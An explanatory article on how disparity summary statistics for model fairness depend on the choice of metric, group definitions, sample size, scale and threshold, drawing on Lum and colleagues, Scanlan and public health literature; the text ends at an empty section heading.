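# What fairness summary statistics cannot tell you: thresholds, group definitions and context

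## What a disparity summary statistic measures and what it leaves open

Organisations use statistical models to help decide who gets a job interview or a loan, and whose face matches a passport photo. These models often work better for some groups of people than for others, or favour some groups more often. A disparity summary statistic is a single number that measures how far apart the model's results are for different groups. A difference of zero, or a ratio of one, means that the results were equal.

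"Disparity" here means a difference between groups, whether or not it is unfair. Public health writers make the same distinction. The World Health Organization's *Chapter 19. Assessing inequality using summary measures of health inequality* uses "inequality" for the measured difference and "inequity" only for differences that are unfair. Writers on machine learning use terms more loosely, often calling a model "biased" whenever its performance differs between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) describes this usage as overloaded.

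With two or three large groups, a bar chart can show the disparities without a summary statistic. Lum and colleagues point out that charts become impractical when there are dozens of groups, or when a developer has to choose among hundreds or thousands of candidate models.

### One table and five summaries

Suppose a firm is choosing between two models, Model A and Model B, to pick which job applicants to interview. It runs both on the same 5,000 past applications, 1,000 from each of five age bands. A panel of recruiters has read every application and recorded who deserved an interview. Accuracy is the share of applicants on whom the model and the panel agree. The selection rate is the share of applicants the model picks. The figures are invented.

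| Age of applicant | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 91% | 83% | 28% | 16% |
| 30–39 | 90% | 92% | 36% | 20% |
| 40–49 | 90% | 92% | 40% | 24% |
| 50–59 | 89% | 91% | 32% | 18% |
| 60 and over | 80% | 82% | 24% | 12% |
| Mean of the five | 88% | 88% | 32% | 18% |

Accuracy and selection rate are base metrics, which measure how a model treats or serves each group separately. Age band is the grouping variable, the attribute the firm uses to sort people for comparison. A disparity summary statistic takes one column of the table and returns one number. Lum and colleagues call it a "meta-metric" because it is computed from other metrics, and they collected the versions used in research papers and software toolkits. The next table gives four of these versions and the variance, which Lum and colleagues added. $Y_k$ is the base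 metric in group $k$, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\bar{Y}$ is the plain average of the $K$ values. The ratio has no unit, the variance is in squared percentage points, and the other results are in percentage points.

| Summary | Formula | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | $\max_k Y_k - \min_k Y_k$ | 11 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
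| Max-min ratio | $\max_k Y_k \,/\, \min_k Y_k$ | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | $\max_k \lvert Y_k - \bar{Y} \rvert$ | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean absolute deviation | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lvert Y_k - \bar{Y} \rvert$ | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k - \bar{Y})^2$ | 20.5 | 25.5 | 40 | 20 |

On accuracy, model B is more even-handed by the first three summaries and model A by the last two. The raw columns show why. Model A does about equally well for four bands and badly for the fifth. Model B does badly for two bands, though neither is quite as far below the average as model A's fifth. The first three formulas use only the extreme values, so one group far behind dominates the result. The other two use every group, so two groups moderately behind can outweigh one group far behind.

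The summaries divide differently on selection rates. Model B selects fewer people overall, so its gaps are smaller in percentage points, and four of the five summaries favour it. The ratio favours Model A, because applicants in their forties are 1.67 times as likely to be selected as those over 60 under Model A, and twice as likely under Model B. The generalized entropy index, a measure of income inequality adopted by IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, also measures differences relative to the mean. With exponent 2, it favours Model A as well, at 0.016 against 0.025 for Model B.

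Someone could make either model in the table look fairer just by choosing which statistics to report. A manager who preferred Model B could report that it has the smaller max-min difference on both base metrics. A colleague who preferred Model A could cite the mean absolute deviation for accuracy and the ratio for selection rates, and both would be telling the truth. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) warns of "fairwashing", in which someone cherry-picks a simple measure to give a false impression that a system respects ethical values.

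The formulas also leave out which group has which score and how large each group is. If two of Model A's accuracy figures were swapped, so that applicants over 60 got 91 per cent and those under 30 got 80, all five summaries would stay the same, although the lower accuracy would affect a different group. A band of twenty people would also count as much as a band of twenty thousand. Some versions weight groups by size, and the World Health Organization's chapter treats the choice of whether to weight as partly ethical, since weighting treats all individuals equally while not weighting treats all groups equally.

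Toolkits differ in which selection rate they use as the numerator of the ratio. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, as its *Common fairness metrics* explains. Models A and B would therefore score 0.60 and 0.50 in Fairlearn, where a higher number is better. The impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule, a US enforcement guideline for employment, compares with 0.8, also divides by the highest rate.

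Real evaluations meet the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms, and one of its measures is the false match rate, the frequency with which an algorithm takes photos of two different people for the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, breaks this rate down by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, which makes fifty groups. For each algorithm NIST then prints five different summaries of the same group rates:

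- the worst rate divided by the best;
- the worst divided by the ordinary average;
- the worst divided by the geometric mean;
- the average distance from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale;
- the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality.

It does not combine them into an overall verdict. NIST also has separate tables for false non-matches, where the algorithm fails to recognise that two photos show the same person, and it says the relative importance of the two errors depends heavily on the application.

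Some measures avoid the need to choose groups by looking at how unequally a system serves individuals. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested whether these could replace group measures for systems that suggest products or films. It ranked models from most to least fair under each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. The study counted two rankings as equivalent if τ exceeded 0.9. No individual measure consistently met that threshold with any group measure, and the most reliable pairing had a τ of 0.71 to 0.79.

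### Three things one might want to equalise

Evaluators have to choose a base metric before they choose a summary statistic, and most of the disagreement about what fairness requires is about which base metric to use. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for comparing groups, and nearly all belong to one of three families.

Under *equal selection rates*, usually called demographic parity or statistical parity, the model selects the same share of every group. The criterion doesn't depend on whether the people selected were suitable, so it is easy to compute without a panel of recruiters, but also easy to satisfy in a silly way, such as by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another.

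A model has equal error rates when it picks the same share of the applicants the panel thought suitable in every group (the true positive rate), and wrongly picks the same share of those the panel thought unsuitable in every group (the false positive rate). Researchers call this equalized odds, or separation. To report a single number, a toolkit has to combine the comparisons of these two rates. Fairlearn computes the difference between the highest and lowest group rates for each and reports the larger difference, so readers can't tell from the number alone which kind of error is unequal.

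Many models output a probability, which a cutoff then turns into a yes or no decision. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30 per cent of people given a 30 per cent chance turn out to have the outcome. Calibration within groups requires this to be true in each group, so that a score of 30 per cent means the same for an applicant aged 25 as for one aged 62. A slightly weaker form of this criterion is called sufficiency.

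The second and third families both depend on the recorded outcome. If the firm's recruiters undervalue older applicants, a model that accurately reproduces their judgments will have low error rates in every age band.

When outcome rates differ between groups, these criteria generally cannot all hold at once. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibration conflicts with balanced errors, and Chouldechova found a closely related result. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett give the exceptions as equal outcome rates, perfect prediction and a few limited special cases.

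Suppose a model picks 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones in each of two groups, so that its error rates are equal. If half of the first group is suitable, the model picks 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable people out of every hundred applicants, so 80 per cent of its picks are suitable. If only a fifth of the second group is suitable, it picks 16 of each, so half of its picks are suitable. Being picked is therefore weaker evidence of suitability in the second group, and any correction to that must change the error rates.

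The conflict between fairness measures is older than machine learning. Regoli and colleagues recount that researchers on educational and employment tests developed several statistical measures of fairness after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and by the mid-1970s had found them mutually incompatible. This work had mostly faded by the end of the decade, probably in part because nobody could agree on which standard defined unfair discrimination. More recently, Benger and Ligett show that when a model's input data reveal group membership, approximate versions of equal error rates and calibration trade off continuously. A developer can therefore violate both slightly instead of giving up one entirely, but still has to choose the balance between them.

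### Gaps that chance produces

The percentages in the invented table come from one batch of applicants, and another batch would have given slightly different ones. This variation is called sampling error. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ people, its typical size, the standard error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, a check on 10 people will typically miss that figure by about 13 points, and a check on 10,000 people by 0.4. Sampling error also pushes the summaries themselves upward on average, as Lum and colleagues show. A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one of its size. Model A's 11-point accuracy gap between the youngest and oldest bands is about seven standard errors wide, which chance practically never produces. With 20 applicants per band instead of 1,000, it would be about one standard error wide, and chance produces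 a gap that wide roughly a third of the time. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of comparing the bare number with a fixed disparity threshold, because it treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. But a statistically significant gap can be too small to matter in practice. With a million applicants in each band, an accuracy gap of a fifth of a point would be significant, though few people would care about it. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* treats a p-value, the usual output of a significance test, as a judgement of an effect against sampling variation, and not necessarily as a measure of practical significance.

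### What remains once the number is right

Suppose the firm has done all of this carefully. It has chosen accuracy as its metric and the max-min difference as its summary, and it finds that Model A is 11 points less accurate for applicants over 60 than for those under 30, give or take three. The firm still has to decide whether it should use the model.

Lum and colleagues try to make disparity statistics more accurate, but they write in closing that their measurements cannot show whether the observed disparities are acceptable or whether the grouping variables were appropriate. They call these judgements subjective and say that making them requires understanding the context in which people will use the model. A large disparity typically means that somebody should investigate further, but a small one does not show that a system is harmless, just as a clean security test does not show that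 a computer is completely secure.

So the firm still faces three questions.

1. **Is the gap acceptable?** Eleven points might be intolerable in a model that rejects people outright and tolerable in one that only decides which applications a recruiter reads first. It might also matter why the gap exists, what it would cost to shrink it, and who would bear that cost.

2. **Were these the right groups?** Somebody drew the age bands at round birthdays. Regoli and colleagues note that applicants under 30 may do as well as those over 60 while those aged 20 to 25 do far worse than those aged 60 to 65, so different lines could have made a gap appear or vanish. And the firm compared ages at all because it had dates of birth on file; it may have no record of disability or religion.

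3. **What would a gap at the intersection of several groups mean?** A model can treat men and women alike, and Black and white applicants alike, and still treat Black women very differently from white men. If the firm divides its applicants by age, sex and race together and finds a gap of 25 points in one small cell, that could be a disadvantage particular to those people, the sum of disadvantages already visible in the larger groups, or sampling error in a cell of nine applicants.

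## How sample size, number of groups and choice of scale change the number

A disparity summary statistic can change a lot even when the model and the people it serves stay the same. It tends to grow when the evaluator has less data or splits the same data into more groups. It can also rise or fall when someone counts rejections instead of selections, or moves the decision cutoff (the score above which an applicant gets a positive decision).

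### Sampling error looks like disparity

Even if a model is equally accurate for every group, an evaluator who tests it on a sample from each will, by chance, measure some groups slightly above the true accuracy and others slightly below. These errors create a spread between the groups' results, and they can't cancel out in the summary statistic because a spread can't be negative.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive exactly how large the overstatement is. Write $\mu_k$ for the true value of the base metric in group $k$, $Y_k$ for the measured value and $\sigma_k$ for its standard error, and assume that the errors in different groups are independent. The sum of squares inside the variance expands to

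$$\sum_k (Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 = \sum_k Y_k^2 - K\bar{Y}^2.$$

The expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. So $\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2] = \mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2$, and $\mathbb{E}[\bar{Y}^2] = \bar{\mu}^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$. Putting these in gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (Y_k - \bar{Y})^2\Big] = \sum_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2 + \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2,$$

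and dividing by $K-1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{var}}(Y)] = M_{\text{var}}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

On average, then, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean sampling variance of the groups.

The mean absolute deviation has no such tidy formula, but Jensen's inequality shows that it errs in the same direction. For a convex function, one that curves or bends upward, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so

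$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert Y_k - \bar{Y} \rvert \;\geq\; \lvert \mathbb{E}[Y_k - \bar{Y}] \rvert = \lvert \mu_k - \bar{\mu} \rvert.$$

Suppose a group's true score equals the mean, and sampling error moves its measured score three points up or three points down with equal chance. The measured score still averages out to the mean, but its average distance from the mean is three points. Sampling error also inflates the max-min difference, because on average the best measured score is better than the best true score, and the worst measured score is worse than the worst true score.

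With small samples and many groups, the measured gap between the best and worst groups can be much larger than the true gap. Suppose a model is right for exactly 80 per cent of people in each of 100 groups, and the evaluator tests it on 50 people from each. The standard error for each group is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50} \approx 0.057$. The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve lie about five standard errors apart on average, so the evaluator should expect a gap of about 28 percentage points, with the best group measured at about 93 per cent and the worst at about 65 per cent, although the true gap is zero. If the 80 per cent were a selection rate instead, the lowest measured rate would be about 0.70 of the highest, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

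The next table uses the same model and the same 5,000 people, and only the number of groups the evaluator sorts them into varies. Every true disparity is zero. The figures are normal approximations, in percentage points except for the variance, which is in squared percentage points.

| Groups | People in each | Standard error | Expected max-min difference | Expected mean absolute deviation | Expected variance |
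|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 250 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 4.0 | 18 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.7 | 28 | 4.5 | 32 |

In the invented hiring example, the accuracy of Models A and B had variances of 20.5 and 25.5 across five age bands. A model that was equally accurate for every group would probably show a higher variance than either if it were tested on 100 groups of 50.

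Smaller groups have larger standard errors, which raise every summary statistic in the table. Adding groups also raises the max-min difference, because it becomes more likely that some group will have an unusually high or low result by chance. With 50 people per group, the expected max-min difference is about 13 points for five groups and 28 for a hundred, while the expected variance is 32 in both cases.

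Lum and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with real disparities. They split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups, spaced the groups' true performance evenly up to 0.9, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. All the summaries they tried came out too high, and the error grew with the number of groups.

Comparing disparities across different grouping variables is risky because the number and size of the groups affect the measured disparity. Lum and colleagues give the example of a text classifier whose developers check accuracy by the author's age, in 15 groups, and by language, in 40. If people were spread evenly across the groups, the measured disparity would tend to be higher for language even if the true disparities were identical, and the developers might spend their effort on the wrong problem. When people are spread unevenly, a variable with few groups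 can show the larger disparity if some of those groups are tiny. Trying to remove a disparity that isn't there may also reduce accuracy, possibly for every group.

### Subtracting the noise

Since the formula gives the size of the overstatement in the variance, the evaluator can estimate it and take it off:

$$\hat{M}_{\text{var}} = M_{\text{var}}(Y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2, \qquad \hat{\sigma}_k^2 = \frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k},$$

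where $n_k$ is the number of people in group $k$. Lum and colleagues trace this corrected estimator to the statistician William Cochran, who published it in 1954, and to later work on meta-analysis, where researchers want to know how much the results of several studies differ beyond chance. If the answer is negative, the usual practice is to report zero.

For Model A's accuracy in the hiring example, the mean sampling variance is about 1 squared percentage point, so the correction only lowers the variance from 20.5 to 19.5. With 20 applicants in each band instead of 1,000, the mean sampling variance would be about 52. Chance alone could then easily produce the same observed spread, so the corrected variance would be zero.

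A corrected number still needs an interval around it, and the standard way to compute one is the bootstrap. For a group of 50 people, the evaluator draws 50 times from the group with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. After doing this for every group, the evaluator recomputes the summary, repeats the whole procedure hundreds of times, and keeps the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. When the method works properly, these intervals contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the percentage actually achieved the coverage.

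For disparity summaries the coverage can be terrible. The measured value $Y_k$ already contains sampling error, and resampling treats it as the truth and adds sampling error again. Lum and colleagues work out the variance of a resampled value $Y_k^*$, which in terms of the original sampling variance $\sigma_k^2$ comes to

$$\text{Var}(Y_k^*) = \left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\sigma_k^2.$$

In the example of 100 equal groups, the evaluator would expect a variance of 32 in the original data and about 63, nearly twice as much, in each bootstrap sample. The correction subtracts only about 31, which leaves 32, the same as the uncorrected variance in the original data. The bootstrap interval then sits well above zero, and the evaluator reports with great confidence a disparity that does not exist.

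The remedy is to subtract both rounds of noise from each bootstrap sample. This is the double-corrected estimator:

$$\hat{M}_{\text{var}}^{*} = M_{\text{var}}(Y^*) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right) s_k^2, \qquad s_k^2 = \frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}.$$

Lum and colleagues tested the three versions on 100 simulated groups with a total of about 5,000 people. Either every group had 50 members or group sizes ranged from 10 to 90. True performance was either 0.8 for every group or evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9 across groups. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 nominal 95 per cent intervals that contained the true variance.

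| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

The zeros are expected, since an interval pushed upward will miss a true value at the very bottom of the scale. The 15.4 is more surprising, because the true variance in that scenario is 0.055 and sampling error adds only about 0.004, so the estimate is off by about 7 per cent. But the interval is also narrow, and after two rounds of noise it usually misses the true value.

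Lum and colleagues tested the correction on the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from a 1994 US census database that fairness researchers often use as a benchmark. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and measured how its results varied across five racial groups and eight age bands. American Indian and Eskimo people made up only 0.9 per cent of the test data, and people over 85 made up 0.1 per cent, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identified, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age. An analyst using them would have reported a definite disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

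That result shows that the usual method implies more certainty than the data can support. It doesn't show that the model served the groups equally well, because with so few high earners in the smallest groups, the data could also be consistent with a sizeable true gap. Evaluators sometimes deal with the problem by dropping small groups, but Lum and colleagues object that this risks further marginalising already marginalised people.

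The double correction applies to the variance, whose units are hard to picture, and not to the max-min difference that Fairlearn prints. Lum and colleagues tested only one kind of bootstrap and a few simulated scenarios, and they recommend comparing their method with the many existing methods from meta-analysis.

### Newer ways of allowing for chance

Some methods from 2026 leave the summary as it is and test whether chance could explain it. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, applies a permutation test to the largest gap between any two groups. The auditor shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among people with the same recorded outcome and recomputes the largest gap each time. The shuffled data have the same number of groups and the same group sizes as the real data, so their largest gaps are inflated in the same way. With 100 groups of 50 people at 80 per cent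 accuracy, shuffling would typically produce a gap of about 28 points, so chance could explain an observed gap of that size. The procedure flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, with a warning that too little data is not evidence of equality.

An evaluator can use a permutation test to check whether there is a disparity, but not to estimate how much of it is real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score for doing both, called the "significant excess". The evaluator compares each group with everyone else and puts a confidence interval around the gap. If the interval contains zero, the group scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A 10-point gap scores 4 if its interval runs from 4 to 16, and zero if it runs from −3 to 23. Averaging the scores over all groups gives one number in the units of the original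 metric. The paper also bases a training method on this idea, so that a model loses less accuracy to "fixing" gaps that are probably noise.

Significant excess avoids overstating a gap but can understate one. A small group with a real 10-point disadvantage may score zero until there is enough data about it, and then its score rises even though the model hasn't changed. An organisation with little data would therefore look better on this measure than one with the same model and plenty of data. A low significant excess means little unless the group sizes are also reported.

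Comparing two gaps is harder still, because sampling error can inflate one more than the other. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) ask whether an audit can detect changes in disparities caused by updating a model. In one of their examples, the old model has a rate of 50 per cent in both groups, and the updated model has 50 per cent in one group and 55 in the other, so the true gap has grown by 5 points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, sampling error inflates the old model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the new model's by only 0.04, because a gap that is already large rarely changes sign by chance. Subtracting the old measured gap from the new one therefore gives an average growth of only about 3 points.

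Repeating the audit over ten periods and averaging the results makes the estimates cluster more tightly, but around 3 instead of the true value of 5. The narrower intervals may therefore miss the true value more often.

The choice of interval method also affects an audit's conclusions. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits with a decision margin of half a percentage point, Ceross and Zhu compared the ordinary bootstrap interval with the "basic" one, which flips the interval around the estimate without changing its width. Switching to the basic interval raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, including 13 false findings that disparity had fallen. Coverage fell from about 92 to 85 per cent. A company that chose between the two methods after seeing the results would be tempted to pick the one that made it look better.

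### Difference or ratio, selected or rejected

With enough data, sampling error becomes negligible. The choice of scale makes a difference however large the sample is.

Suppose two groups of applicants take a test. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but the lower-scoring group's average is half a standard deviation below the other's, so about 31 per cent of the lower group score above the higher group's average. An employer interviews everyone who scores above a cutoff. If it interviews a share $p$ of the higher group, it interviews a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - 0.5)$ of the lower group, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The impact ratio here is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, and the rejection ratio is the same calculation using rejection rates.

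| Selected, higher group | Selected, lower group | Difference in points | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.4 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 9.0% | 11.0 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 19.1 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 | 0.92 | 2.52 |

The applicants and their scores are the same in every row. As the employer lowers the cutoff, the impact ratio moves steadily towards equality while the rejection ratio moves steadily away from it. The difference in percentage points grows to a peak of about 20, then shrinks. An employer who switched from the middle row's cutoff to the bottom row's would go from clearly failing the four-fifths rule to clearly passing it, but the lower group would go from being 1.4 times as likely to be rejected to 2.5 times as likely.

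James Scanlan, a lawyer in Washington, has argued since 1987 that the choice of measure can change which employer looks most biased. In *Race and Mortality Revisited*, Scanlan (2014) imagines four employers who each hire from two groups with the same gap in scores. They take 20, 40, 70 and 80 per cent of the higher-scoring group. The most selective employer looks most likely to be biased when they are ranked by the ratio of hiring rates. Ranking them by the ratio of rejection rates reverses the order. Percentage-point differences give a third order, and odds ratios give a fourth.

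The pattern appears in real data as well as in invented bell curves. Scanlan shows that in the United States in 2004, 31.0 per cent of Black people and 14.9 per cent of white people had incomes below 125 per cent of the poverty line, a ratio of 2.08. Below 75 per cent of the line, the shares were 17.8 and 7.2 per cent, a ratio of 2.48. If incomes had risen so that only the people in this lower group were still poor, the relative difference in poverty would have increased, while the relative difference in avoiding poverty would have shrunk from 1.23 to 1.13.

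Scanlan argues that US regulators made this mistake with mortgages. Concerned about large racial differences in rejection rates, they encouraged lenders to relax their criteria but kept judging them by the ratio of rejection rates. A lender that relaxed its criteria would tend to look more discriminatory by that ratio.

Ruggieri and colleagues (2023), quoted by Regoli and colleagues, describe the choice between a difference and a ratio as "apparently innocuous" but of "enormous impact" on decisions. Suppose one model selects 95 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women, and another selects 4 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women. A rule that allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points would reject the first model and pass the second. A rule that requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 would do the opposite, since the ratios are 0.84 and 0.50. A developer can therefore satisfy the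 difference rule by selecting hardly anyone, or the ratio rule by selecting nearly everyone.

### The argument in health statistics

Public health researchers have long argued over these choices because they want to know whether disparities are growing or shrinking as the underlying rates change. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk, Lynch and colleagues, 2005), a guide published by the US National Center for Health Statistics, reports infant mortality in the United States for 1990 and 2000. Over that period, the rate fell from 16.9 to 13.6 deaths per 1,000 births for babies of non-Hispanic Black mothers, and from 6.6 to 4.9 for babies of Asian or Pacific Islander mothers, the group with the lowest rate. The difference between the two groups fell from 10.3 to 8.7 deaths per 1,000, but the percentage difference rose from 156% to 178%.

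Their other main example is breast cancer screening. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of women aged 40 and over with a recent mammogram rose from 52.7 to 68.0 per cent among non-Hispanic white women and from 45.2 to 60.2 per cent among Hispanic women. The relative disparity in having a mammogram fell from 16.6 to 13.0 per cent, while the relative disparity in not having one rose from 13.7 to 19.6 per cent.

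Keppel and colleagues thought no single measure could be right for every purpose. They recommended reporting both absolute and relative differences, and expressing relative differences in terms of the adverse event, such as missing a mammogram, when comparing different health indicators. Using the adverse event makes figures comparable, but this convention also determines whether many disparities appear to rise or fall. Scanlan complains that it replaced a measure that tended to show falling disparities in care with an equally flawed one that tended to show rising disparities.

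Scanlan reports that Harper, Lynch and colleagues argue that when an absolute and a relative measure give conflicting results, each is valid in its own way, and choosing between them requires a value judgement. *Measuring health disparities* reports that Harper and colleagues applied seven measures to US lung cancer rates from 1992 to 2006, and that other researchers found some summary measures showing that disparity had grown and others showing that it had shrunk.

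Scanlan has two replies, and the smaller one is arithmetical. People who compare a relative measure with an absolute one usually forget that there are two relative measures, one for selection and one for rejection. Whenever one of them disagrees with the absolute difference about whether a gap has grown, the other must agree with it. Suppose the difference between two selection rates grows while their ratio moves closer to one. The lower rate must have risen, and the higher rate must have risen by more, so rejections in the group with the higher rate have become rarer. The relative gap in rejections is the difference divided by that group's rejection rate, so it has grown too.

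The larger reply is that whether the disparity has changed is a factual question. The same forces lower a group's selection rate and raise its rejection rate, so it makes no sense to conclude that they have both strengthened and weakened. Scanlan would instead estimate how far apart the two underlying distributions are by converting each rate to a position on the normal curve and subtracting: $\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)$. The result is 0.5 for every row of the table above and 0.54 at both income lines in the poverty data. For mammograms, it rises from 0.19 in 1990 to 0.21 in 1998, which Scanlan regards as no meaningful change.

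One weakness of the proposal, which Scanlan concedes, is that nobody can usually be sure the underlying distributions are normal, since two percentages can't reveal the shape of the curves they came from. But there is a more basic reason to doubt that it should replace the other measures. Scanlan wants to know how strongly some force is acting on a group, and such a measure can reasonably stay constant when the cutoff moves. Other people want to know what happened to the group, which depends on the cutoff. An employer who sets a needlessly high cutoff can turn a modest difference in scores into a very lopsided set of hires, and a measure that comes to 0.5 with or without the high cutoff doesn't show this.

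Whether a disparity has grown or shrunk can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Around the introduction of a report card programme for coronary bypass operations, the rate of surgery rose from 3.6 to 8.0 per cent among white patients and from 0.9 to 3.0 per cent among Black patients. The difference grew from 2.7 to 5.0 percentage points, while the ratio of the white rate to the Black rate fell from 4.0 to 2.7. The researchers who studied the change used the difference and concluded that the programme had increased racial disparity. Others inferred that paying hospitals for performance would do the same, and Massachusetts responded by adding a disparity measure to its own payment scheme.

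Scanlan points out that the ratio of the rates fell from 4.0 to 2.7 and the estimated distance between the distributions from 0.57 to 0.48, so whatever was holding Black patients back had, if anything, weakened. That seems plausible as a claim about causes. But for every thousand patients in each group, white patients had 27 more operations than Black patients before the report cards and 50 more afterwards. If the operations helped patients, the gap in benefit widened. So Harper and colleagues seem right that choosing a measure can involve values, and Scanlan seems right that a change in any one measure is poor evidence about causes.

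### What a threshold has to specify

Suppose the firm from the hiring example sets a disparity threshold of five for the gap between age bands. Five percentage points would be a possible limit, but a ratio of five would allow almost any disparity. *The Target Study* (2022), a framework for measuring disparities between social groups, defines the threshold separately for each scale, as a number above 0 for differences and above 1 for ratios. If the firm uses a ratio, it also has to state whether it is comparing selection rates or rejection rates. On either scale, it has to state the decision cutoff, since the same applicants can pass at one cutoff and fail at another.

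The firm also needs a reference point. Keppel and colleagues compared racial and ethnic disparities in early prenatal care in Maine and Mississippi. Measured from the best-off group in each state, the average deviation was 8.0 points in Maine and 10.8 in Mississippi. Measured from each state's overall rate, it was 7.7 in Maine and 5.7 in Mississippi, so the order reversed. The best-off group is a natural reference, but Keppel and colleagues warn that it may be very small and have an unstable rate. If that group's rate is high by chance, every other group can look disadvantaged.

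Whether a model can meet a limit on the max-min difference also depends on the number and size of the groups. A five-point limit is demanding but feasible with five bands of 1,000 applicants each, where chance alone produces a gap of about three points. Even a perfectly equal model would exceed that limit almost every time with 100 groups of 50.

The hardest part is deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a firm measures a gap of 7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3 to 11. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags a group only if the data show that its gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the firm would not be flagged, because its interval extends below 5. The same paper certifies a model as fair if the intervals contain zero, which the firm's interval does not. This second rule favours small samples, because having fewer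 applicants widens the intervals and makes them more likely to contain zero. A stricter rule would grant approval only when the whole interval lies below the tolerance, so too little data would count against the firm.

Under that stricter rule the firm has shown neither that its gap is acceptable nor that it is too large. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) complains that most methods stop at this point, without specifying whether to change the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. More data is the obvious choice here, but it may be expensive. As *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) explains, the closer the true gap is to the tolerance, the more people an audit needs. For two equal groups and a one-sided test, the number in each is roughly

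$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{(\tau - U_{\text{tol}})^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the true gap, $U_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of a single person's result in each group, and the two $z$ values set the permitted rates of false alarms and missed gaps. With accuracy near 80 per cent, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing a real excess, the firm would need about 800 applicants per band to show that a true gap of 10 points exceeds a tolerance of five. For a true gap of 7 points it would need about 5,000, and for one of 6 points about 20,000.

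## Why a gap need not be unfair and equality need not be fair

With enough data, a firm can confirm that a gap is real and measure its size, but it can't be sure that its model treats anyone unfairly. A model can estimate everyone's risk correctly, apply the same decision cutoff to all of them, and still make errors at different rates in different groups.

### Correct risks, unequal error rates

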